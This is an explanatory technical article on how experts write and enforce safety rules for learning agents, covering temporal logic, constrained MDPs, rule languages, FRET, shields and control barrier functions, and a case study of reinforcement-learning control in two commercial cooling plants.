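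Time windows can also exclude more than a reader notices. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) expresses "Always avoid a collision between payload and obstacles" with an "always" that covers only times 0 to 5. That is enough if the task ends by then. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, require a simulated F-16 to stay within 5% of its target airspeed during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run:

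G[50,60] (|speed − target| / target ≤ 0.05)

This formula permits any speed in the first 50 seconds.

Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a system is from breaking a rule. This measure, called *robustness*, is positive when the system satisfies the formula with a margin and negative when it violates it. For the separation rule, robustness is the smallest value of distance − 0.25 during the flight. A drone whose closest approach is 0.40 metres scores 0.15, and one whose closest approach is 0.10 metres scores −0.15. The score is more informative than a pass or a fail, but averaging it over many runs can hide how often the system fails. In the hardest test that Beirami and Islam ran, two safety filters had the same mean robustness, 0.017, but the aircraft met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs with one filter and 15 of 20 with the other.

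For language-model agents, timing rules mostly concern the order of actions. Kamath and colleagues let developers require that one tool call come before another. In the shop, the agent may look up an order only after looking up the customer by e-mail. Their rule also requires that the customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that customer. The written policy's sentence about identity does not mention ownership, but without that condition a customer could confirm their own identity and then ask about someone else's order.

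The main disadvantage of temporal logic is that few domain experts can read it, and people who can read it still misread it. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) warns that requirements about time are often full of subtleties.

### A cost with a budget

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent receives not only the reward r(s,a) but also one or more costs cᵢ(s,a), each with a budget dᵢ. The problem is to find the policy π that solves:

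maximise E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E_π[Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here E_π is the average over the episodes the policy might produce, m is the number of costs, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight.

For the separation rule, an engineer could assign a cost of 1 to every step the drone spends too close to an obstacle. For the recovery rule, the cost would apply only to steps after the drone has been too close for two seconds, which again requires a timer. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to turn such rules about history into costs using a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the events that move the system between them. The drone's automaton could have the states "clear", "too close for one step", "too close for two steps" and so on, with a cost only on the last, "too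 close for too long". The agent can also see which state the automaton is in, so it can learn how near it is to a violation. Letting the agent see the state led to fewer violations in nine of 12 tasks in OpenAI's Safety Gym.

Like the taxi's limit on average collisions, the drone's budget permits rare disasters. Suppose each flight has 1,000 steps, and ignore discounting for now. In 99 flights out of 100, the drone never comes too close, but in the other it is too close at every step.

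| Drone | Cost per flight | Mean cost | Within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually perfect, rarely disastrous | 0 in 99 flights, 1,000 in one | 10 | Yes |
| Slightly too close every time | 30 in every flight | 30 | No |

The budget of 25 is the one that Quint and colleagues used in Safety Gym.

Training can favour rare disasters. Suppose the only two routes are a safe one with no cost and a short cut that earns more reward but has a cost of 1,000. Under a budget of 25, the best policy takes the short cut at random in one flight out of 40, because that uses up the budget exactly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random.

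Discounting creates another gap because it gives later violations less weight. If γ is 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as the same violation at the start. Discounting makes sense for money, but a collision is no less serious for happening later. Roy and colleagues avoid this by giving every step equal weight when they measure costs.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter alternatives. One limits the probability of failure by assigning a cost of 1 when the agent enters a failure state. If the disastrous flight counts as a failure, the first drone has a failure probability of 1%, which would break a limit of 0.1%. Another limits the average cost of the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst 1% of that drone's flights have an average cost of 1,000, far above 25. Using this measure usually requires specialised algorithms. A budget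 of zero would also work in principle, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. But limits that allow no violations are much harder for an agent to learn.

With a budget, the expert does not have to decide how heavily to penalize each violation, which Roy and colleagues show can be hard. They trained an agent in a video-game setting to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first put penalties in the reward and tried seven weights for each requirement. With the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. CMDP algorithms commonly adjust the penalty weights themselves, raising a weight while the agent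 is over budget and lowering it when the agent is under.

But an expert may not know whether 25 is a sensible budget. Roy and colleagues therefore suggest using only costs of 0 or 1, so that the budget becomes a share of time. A drone pilot can judge whether "too close for at most 1% of the time" is acceptable. However, 1% of a ten-minute flight is six seconds, and the budget treats six one-second lapses, which the recovery rule allows, the same as one six-second lapse, which it forbids.

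### Trigger, check and enforce

Rules can also state what should happen when an agent is about to do something risky. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an assistant with access to financial tools to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment is routine, but the user may know other people called Bob. This rule makes the assistant ask for confirmation unless the money is going to a family member:

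```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Each part has a separate job:

- `rule` gives the rule a name, and `end` closes it.
- `trigger` names the event that prompts the check. It can be an action the agent is about to take, a change of state, the end of the task, or an event specific to the field, such as a car detecting a red light.
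- `check` lists the predicates, with `!` for "not". The rule takes effect only if all of them are true, so they describe the danger rather than the safe condition.
- `enforce` lists one or more responses. The system can ask the user, have the language model re-examine its plan, carry out a specified action, or stop.

The language has no "or", so an expert who wants to catch both transfers to strangers and transfers above $1,000 must write two rules. It has no time operators either.

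It also does not define `is_to_family_member`. A developer has to write that predicate as a Python function that returns true or false, or have a language model write it. Most of the difficulty is in this function. If the function only checks whether the name "Bob" is in a list of relatives, it will approve a payment to a new employee called Bob, which is the kind of mistake Wang and colleagues want to prevent. A fraud specialist could read the rule in seconds and still not know whether the function compares names or account numbers.

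A version for the drone could use `obstacle_distance_leq`, one of the example predicates that Wang and colleagues give for vehicles:

```
rule @restore_distance
trigger state_change
check obstacle_distance_leq(0.25)
enforce invoke_action(back_away)
end
```

An engineer would have to program `back_away`. Unlike the formulas above, the rule specifies a response, but it does not require the drone to be clear within two seconds. A developer could write a predicate such as `too_close_for(2)`, because predicate functions can use the record of what the agent has done so far. But that predicate would become true only once the two seconds had run out.

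To prevent a violation, the expert has to choose a threshold that leaves time to react. For example, Wang and colleagues' rule for cars takes effect when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, and sets different distances for following, yielding and overtaking. The response also has to suit what the agent is doing, since stopping is a safe default for a bank transfer but not for a drone in mid-air.

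### English, and other ways to avoid the mathematics

The drone's requirement began as an English sentence, which anyone can read but which leaves several questions open. Is the distance measured from the drone's centre or from the tips of its propellers? Do the two seconds start when the drone comes too close, or when its sensors detect this? Is the ground an obstacle? If so, the drone can never land. The other forms require computing the distance, so an engineer has to settle these questions, though the expert may never hear the answers.

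Structured English is a compromise. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences with fixed parts and translates them into temporal logic. The recovery rule could be:

Upon distance < 0.25 Drone shall within 2 seconds satisfy distance >= 0.25

A rule in this form has a condition, a component, a time limit and a response. The writer can also add a probability or a scope. A scope such as "in flight mode" would solve the landing problem.

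The choice between similar words can change what a rule requires. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) explains that "upon" applies at the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies at every moment it is true. The recovery rule means the same with either word. But if the drone must immediately sound an alarm "upon" coming too close, a single beep is enough, whereas with "whenever" the alarm must sound for as long as the drone stays too close.

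Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used the tool to translate 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. Some sentences contained several requirements and others duplicated each other, so they ended up with 117 distinct rules. They also had to replace vague words with numbers, based on the experience of an expert who had run dressing experiments. "Timely" became five time steps in one rule and 30 seconds in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which allows the robot to miss up to one in ten. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with the expert.

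Structured English seems to help experts check rules more than it helps them write them on their own. In the dressing project, two researchers wrote the sentences, and a FRET specialist checked each one with the domain expert. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the industrial partners in an aircraft engine controller project found the structured sentences "much more clear" than the original English.

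First-order logic adds "for every" and "there exists", so one rule can cover any number of objects. Barez and colleagues write a parking rule as ∀i: lb ≤ ‖s − objectᵢ‖, which means that the car must be at least the lower bound lb away from every object. The idea may be easy for people to understand, as they say of such rules, but a driving instructor would probably need help with the symbols. The parking rule contains nothing about time.

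FRET has the opposite limitation. It handles time, but according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), it does not support first-order temporal logic. The drone's rule therefore has to refer to the nearest obstacle rather than to every obstacle, which slightly changes its meaning. Suppose the drone spends 1.5 seconds too close to one tree and then immediately 1.5 seconds too close to another. It restores its distance from each tree in time, but it breaks the nearest-obstacle rule because its distance from the nearest obstacle is too small for three seconds.

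Scenario-based programming lets experts describe one behaviour at a time. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022), each scenario waits for certain events and can then block others. One scenario for a wheeled robot blocks right turns after a left turn until the robot moves forward, so that it does not waste time swinging back and forth. The agent's cost goes up whenever it chooses a blocked action, so this is a budget written in a different notation.

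With three such scenarios, back-and-forth turns fell from about 13 per episode to almost none, and the robot reached its target about 95% of the time instead of 87%. But in a formal check of 60 trained networks, 22 could still make the forbidden turns in some situation. The scenarios are also short computer programs, and Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that users need to know the method.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) give their agent rules in ordinary English rather than formal notation, such as "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". One neural network reads the sentence, marks the forbidden squares in the agent's view, and estimates how many violations the rule allows. A second network uses this information to choose actions. When transferred to new tasks in a simple grid world, the agent earned more reward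 and committed fewer violations than one that processed the sentence and the view together. Yang and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved, and a network that has learned to interpret sentences can misinterpret a new one.

Their test was also easier than real use. The online workers who wrote the sentences had already been told which object the agent should avoid and the exact limit, distance or earlier event that mattered, so they only had to put a precise rule into words. Experts often start with a word like "timely", and someone still has to ask them how many seconds it means.

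## How is a rule enforced, and why is a list of bad states not enough?

A car is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has not yet broken a rule against hitting it, but the crash is unavoidable. Even with the brakes fully on, it will reach the wall at 10 metres per second.

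A program that checks a list of forbidden states, such as "touching the wall", would not detect a problem until the car crashed. To enforce the rule, the program has to keep the car out of every state from which the car can no longer stop in time, which here means every state where the distance to the wall is less than v²/10.

A fixed warning distance doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' rule for cars takes effect when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres. If that vehicle is parked, the car behind can stop in time only if it is travelling at 10 metres per second or less. The warning distance has to grow with speed, as it does in the safe-distance formulas that engineers use for real traffic.

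### Working backwards from the crash

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts states into three groups. An *unsafe* state breaks the rule. A *dangerous* state does not yet break it, but events outside the agent's control could force the agent into an unsafe state whatever it does. The car 30 metres from the wall is in a dangerous state. From a *safe* state, the agent can stay out of unsafe states forever, whatever happens around it.

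A program can find the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe or already marked state, and repeats this until a round marks nothing new. The remaining states are safe.

Suppose a toy car drives along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 4 cells per step. At each step it can slow down by one, hold its speed or speed up by one, and it then moves at the new speed. It crashes if that speed is greater than the number of free cells in front of it. The table shows the round in which the program marks each state as dangerous.

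| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | round 3 | safe |

At speed 4 with five free cells, the car can slow to 3 and move three cells, which leaves two. It can then slow to 2 and move two cells, which leaves none. Its next move must be at least one cell, so it crashes. With six free cells, it has exactly enough room to stop.

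The table also determines which actions to permit, because an action is allowed only if it leads to a safe state. At speed 3 with six free cells, the car may hold its speed or brake, but not speed up. With three free cells, it must brake.

Nothing unexpected can happen to the toy car, so its own actions determine the outcome. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. In one cell just west of a building, the drone can go north or east. Going east takes it into the building, and going north could do the same, because the wind may push the drone northeast. The calculation assumes that the wind always has the worst possible effect, so it classes the cell as dangerous even though a move north might succeed.

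### Building a shield

A *shield* is a component that uses this kind of calculation to block or replace an agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically for a reinforcement-learning agent. Its simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

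1. **Write the rule in temporal logic.** The first two parts are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The third is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where X means "one second later". It requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A fourth part does the same for opening.
2. **Describe how the world behaves.** Water leaves the tank at between 0 and 1 litre per second. It enters at between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and not at all when it is closed. This simplified description is the *abstraction*, and it leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as how much energy the heater uses.
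3. **Combine the two into a game.** One player, the environment, chooses any water level that the abstraction allows. The other player, the agent, chooses the valve position. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. **Solve the game.** The program works backwards, as with the toy car, to find the states from which the agent can always avoid losing. Game theorists call this set the *winning region*.
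5. **Read off the permitted actions.** In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that nobody wrote into the rule. The limit follows because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would bring a tank holding 94 litres to the forbidden 100. Similarly, the shield doesn't let the agent close the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

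A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice, so it works with any algorithm. But replacing an action can disrupt training, because the agent may receive the reward for an action it did not choose.

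Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then lead to a violation. In their simulation of a car driving around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training.

Counting states is impractical for robots whose position and speed vary continuously. Engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead, as do Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They define h as the distance between a robot and an obstacle beyond a safety margin, and require

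dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but must slow down as h shrinks, and h never falls below zero. A filter then picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies the condition.

This works perfectly for a robot that can change its velocity instantly. But a robot with momentum may already be coasting towards an obstacle, and no acceleration it can produce will satisfy the condition. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore let their filter break the condition in such cases, at a penalty. The braking problem remains because a condition on distance alone does not account for the limits of the brakes.

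### Accepting a small risk

A shield that assumes the worst case can be useless when no action is completely safe, such as when any sensor might fail at any moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced the worst-case opponent with probabilities. An autonomous taxi, for example, might have to keep its probability of a collision below 0.5%.

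Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

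Jansen and colleagues set the threshold relative to the safest action available. Their shield permits an action if δ × risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action). With δ = 0.5, it permits up to twice the minimum risk, so the limit is 2% when the safest action has a 1% risk and 40% when the safest has a 20% risk. This version always permits at least one action, but it tolerates the most risk when even the safest action is high-risk. The same δ can also have opposite effects in the two versions. Setting it to 0 blocks every risky action in the first, unless all actions carry some risk, but blocks nothing in the second.

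Both definitions assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a 10% limit on the total risk of disaster. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The risky action passes the test every time, because the agent could take only safe actions from then on. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster.

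Even a shield that keeps count of the risks already taken does not fully solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with some safe policies. For example, suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that always ends in disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit. But a shield sees just one room per run and cannot tell what the agent would have done in the other. If it permits the disastrous action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both will always end in disaster. If it forbids the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that takes it only in that room and is therefore within the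 limit.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that do guarantee the limit and become less restrictive as they process more records of what agents have done. However, these shields may need a very large number of records.

An event with a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen eventually, so engineers usually calculate risk over a limited period, such as a mission or the life of a battery. Looking further ahead takes more computing time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed risks during a two-player game of the video game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

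Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds. In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, it had a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each. Both shields kept the agent further from the lava, and it earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

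In the second test, an adversary patrolled the grid. The agent lost 1 if caught and 0.01 for every step. With a threshold of 0, the shield assumed the adversary would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent soon learned to avoid the adversary and reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably, and its reward stayed low.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were favourable to shields. Software generated each shield's model directly from the grid world, so the model matched the world exactly. The thresholds apply to single actions, so a threshold of 0.01 does not mean that at most 1% of episodes end in lava.

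### Raising the price of violations

The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to train an agent under a cost budget, the form of rule used in a constrained Markov decision process. It needs no model of the environment. The agent maximises a penalised reward:

r(s,a) − λ·c(s,a)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation, and the algorithm adjusts it as training proceeds. As *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule, the update after each round of training is

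λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

where J is the agent's average cost, d is the budget and α is the size of the adjustment. Suppose a drone has a budget of 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the drone's average cost in the first round is 125, λ rises to 1. If the cost then falls to 65, λ rises again, to 1.4. It starts to fall only when the cost drops below 25.

The method can teach an agent to look ahead. A car trained this way can learn to brake 40 metres from a wall, because its estimates of future cost come to include the crash. But it has to crash first, since λ rises only while the agent is over budget.

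The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the policy violates its constraints if the penalty weight λ reacts too slowly to the agent's behaviour, and that training can swing back and forth. Engineers can reduce these swings by also adjusting λ according to how far the agent currently exceeds the limit and how fast that excess is changing. Training a separate weight for each state is harder still, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes doing this stably as an open challenge.

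A correct filter prevents violations even while the agent is learning. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), agents trained behind a filter that simulated the consequences of their actions had no violations in two tasks, with five training runs each. A standard algorithm without constraints accumulated violations before it learned to avoid most of them. In one of the tasks, the filtered agent also earned more reward than the standard one.

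### Checking one action at a time

A gate checks each tool call a language-model agent makes before the call runs. It typically applies its rule only to that call, though it may look back at earlier ones, for example to see whether a customer has confirmed their identity. It does not check what the call will make unavoidable later.

A list of bad states is sometimes enough. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect 16 different items in a maze, where picking up a duplicate ended the episode. One of his checks blocked the agent only when it stood directly in front of a duplicate. This still prevented the mistake, because the agent could always turn away. But the agent wasted effort, since it could still set off towards items it would not be allowed to take.

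A gate can therefore be enough when refusing an action is always safe. For example, a shop's agent can decline to issue a refund at any point without making anything worse. But a gate isn't enough for a car moving towards a wall, because the car will keep moving towards it if the agent does nothing.

Tool-using agents can get into the same position as the car. Suppose an airline's agent must never leave a passenger without a seat, and a passenger asks for an earlier flight. The gate lets the agent cancel the old booking but then blocks the new one because the passenger's fare does not allow it. By then, someone else has taken the old seat. To prevent this, the gate would have had to check whether the new booking was possible before allowing the cancellation, which requires a model of how the booking system works.

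### The guarantee depends on the model

A shield's guarantees hold only if its model of the environment is right. If the model is wrong, the shield can apply a correct rule exactly and still allow an accident. If water can enter the tank at 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. If rain halves the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A shield built for a dry road would let the car get within 40 metres of the wall at that speed, and the car would crash at about 14 metres per second.

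Experts therefore have to describe how the world behaves as well as what they want to forbid. For the tank, "never overflow" is easy to write, but someone also has to know the fastest possible inflow and outflow, including when a pump malfunctions. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model of the world's behavior the main downside of their approach, though they argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state.

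The model only needs to include what matters for safety. A drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address if neither affects collisions. In experiments by Jansen and colleagues, models limited in this way were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones. The researchers also learned how other agents move by observing those agents, so an expert did not have to supply every probability. Deciding what to leave out still takes skill, and if an expert omits something relevant, the shield can't detect the gap.

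Experts can also design the model around worst-case conditions. For example, they might replace a single figure for braking with a range that covers wet roads. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields that must work for every possibility in an uncertain model. The drawback is that a car designed for the worst road will drive slowly even when conditions are good.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, applied shields in a driving simulator. It used a conservative model that was right most of the time, which was enough to enforce the safety rule in those experiments, but each new application required more fine-tuning. When the simulator did something the model ruled out, the shield had to respond to situations that its calculations had treated as impossible.

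Even with a perfect model of the environment, enforcing a rule requires accurate information about the current state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles imperfect perception by choosing actions for a set of states the agent might be in, instead of for one guess. Its guarantee requires carefully collected calibration data, and someone still has to model the part of the environment that matters for safety.

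Even an exact model does not remove all harm. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a look-ahead filter on robot policies that act on camera images and instructions. With an exact simulator, the filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe.

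### Do agents stay safe when the shield is removed?

An engineer might hope to use a shield only during training, because shields can be slow and may need information that a robot lacks once it is in use. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and required the position and intended action of every robot.

The evidence suggests that removing a shield is usually a mistake. In the Snake experiments, researchers trained agents with and without a shield, then had each play 1,000 games under both conditions. The agents in the table earned rewards for cutting off their opponent, a risky tactic. An *informed* shield also penalised the agent for every action it blocked.

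| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had never had a shield did best, because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

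Gadipudi and colleagues found a far more extreme effect when they trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. Robots trained with a standard algorithm behind a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed, although every robot reached its goal. They identify two causes. During training, an attempt to drive into an obstacle had the same result as the safe action that replaced it, so the algorithm could overvalue the dangerous choice. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they never learned to recover from them.

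*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests phasing out the shield by applying it with a probability that falls over time. The agent then experiences the penalties for unsafe actions and can learn to avoid those actions. But this brings back the violations the shield prevented, so it makes sense only where they are tolerable.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead taught the policy to imitate the filter. They generated artificial near-collisions, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the robots to do the same without putting them in danger. They also trained only on the actions the robots had carried out, not the ones the robots had proposed. The resulting policies used only what each robot could sense nearby, and they had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes run without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone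 reached its goal without contact.

This result is the best evidence that an agent can learn to stay safe without its shield, but the safety did not fully carry over to larger teams. The policy was trained with three robots and four obstacles, and when the researchers used it in a team of 16 robots, there were collisions in 7% of episodes.

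## What do expert rules look like in cooling, driving and medicine?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulators. Cooling plants are one of the few places where learned agents have run real equipment within limits that experts set. Driving has a well-known formula for the gap a car must keep, and a common rule in medicine caps the dose a program may recommend.

### Cooling: two sites and 83 limits

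Many large buildings have a central plant that chills water and pumps it around to cool the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran two such plants, one at a university and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls.

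Every five minutes, the agent reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as the water temperature each chiller should aim for and the number of pumps to run. The less energy the plant uses, the higher the reward. The agent has to respect two kinds of limit:

- *Action constraints* apply to the settings themselves. There are 59 of them, and the agent never breaks them, because a program can check a setting before sending it.
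- *Observation constraints* apply to what the sensors read afterwards, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). There are 24 of these. Weather and demand also affect the readings, so nobody can guarantee that the plant will stay within the limits.

The agent makes each decision in four steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every action constraint.
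2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each limited reading will reach.
3. It discards the combination if μ + ασ > u for any reading with an upper limit u. Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α is 1.
4. From the combinations that remain, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tries a promising but less certain one, to collect data.

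Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the networks nearly agree, with σ = 0.2, adding σ to the average gives 44.8°F and the agent keeps the combination. If they disagree more, with σ = 0.6, the result is 45.2°F and the agent discards it. The agent therefore stays further from a limit when its predictions are less certain.

This resembles a shield, but its model of the plant is learned, so it is only as reliable as the model's predictions. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the early networks could predict its records well without using the settings. A filter built on such a network would accept or reject every combination of settings alike. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault. Luo and colleagues found it with a few dozen tests based on engineers' knowledge, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low.

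The team measured the savings by alternating daily between the agent and the plant's existing rule-based controller for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The agent saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% saving to the mixed-use complex and describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The agent met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Its savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is less to optimise.

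### Why the team did not use penalties

Luo and colleagues found the penalty values for soft rules "very hard to elicit", even though soft rules seemed to suit the observation constraints, where small violations were acceptable.

To set a penalty, someone has to decide how much energy saved would justify letting the water run one degree too warm for ten minutes, and then answer a similar question for each of the other 23 readings. Facility managers do not normally think in these terms. According to Luo and colleagues, managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but had never needed to write their limits down so rigorously. For the filter, they only have to state the limits. The team also had the agent look ahead over a fixed period instead of discounting later costs, because managers found a fixed period easier to understand.

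Even the limits could be complicated. One of them was:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature, and the other symbols are measurements or values that the manager chose. The rule appears to be a sliding limit. Suppose l₁ is 50, h₁ is 42, l₂ is 60, h₂ is 80 and h₃ is 52. As the measurement o₁ rises from 60 to 80, the inner part falls steadily from 50 to 42. The rule then adds an allowance of 3 and caps the result at 52. When o₁ is 70, the limit is 49. A manager may well know that the water should be colder when some other reading is high, but few would write it this way without help.

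### The limits changed once the agent was running

The team drew up the list of limits with Trane and the facility managers before the trial, but had to revise some of them later. Sometimes the agent had no permitted action because several limits contradicted each other. The engineers then had to trace which ones conflicted and ask which were necessary.

The team found other mistakes by comparing the agent with the old controller. Several times, the old controller took an action that the agent would also have chosen if the limits had not forbidden it. Some limits on readings were so tight that both the agent and the old controller broke them, and Trane helped to relax these. The old controller had run the building for a long time, so the team could use its actions as examples of acceptable behaviour when testing the new rules. Most new applications of learning agents have no such reference.

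One rule was correct but required looking further ahead than the agent could. To protect the machines, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, a controller therefore has to know that the others can cope for two hours, but the agent's predictions covered only 15 minutes. The engineers wrote their own rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that decision to the network.

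The limits also depended on which sensor they referred to. In one case, the 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared water pipe, while a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the shared sensor would read 45°F. The researchers count this as an improvement, which is correct if the shared sensor is accurate. If that sensor had drifted, the agent would have been supplying water that was too warm while still obeying the rule.

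The old controller automatically takes over when the agent has no permitted action left or when violations exceed a tolerance. Building staff must flip a switch before the agent can take control, and they can take it back at any time.

### What has run since

The trial built on earlier work in Google's own data centres, where *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports average savings of around 30%. The operators wrote the safety constraints, and a control system at each site checked every instruction from the agent again against its own limits. Google at first limited the agent to a narrow operating range, which it planned to widen later, and accepted lower savings in return for safety.

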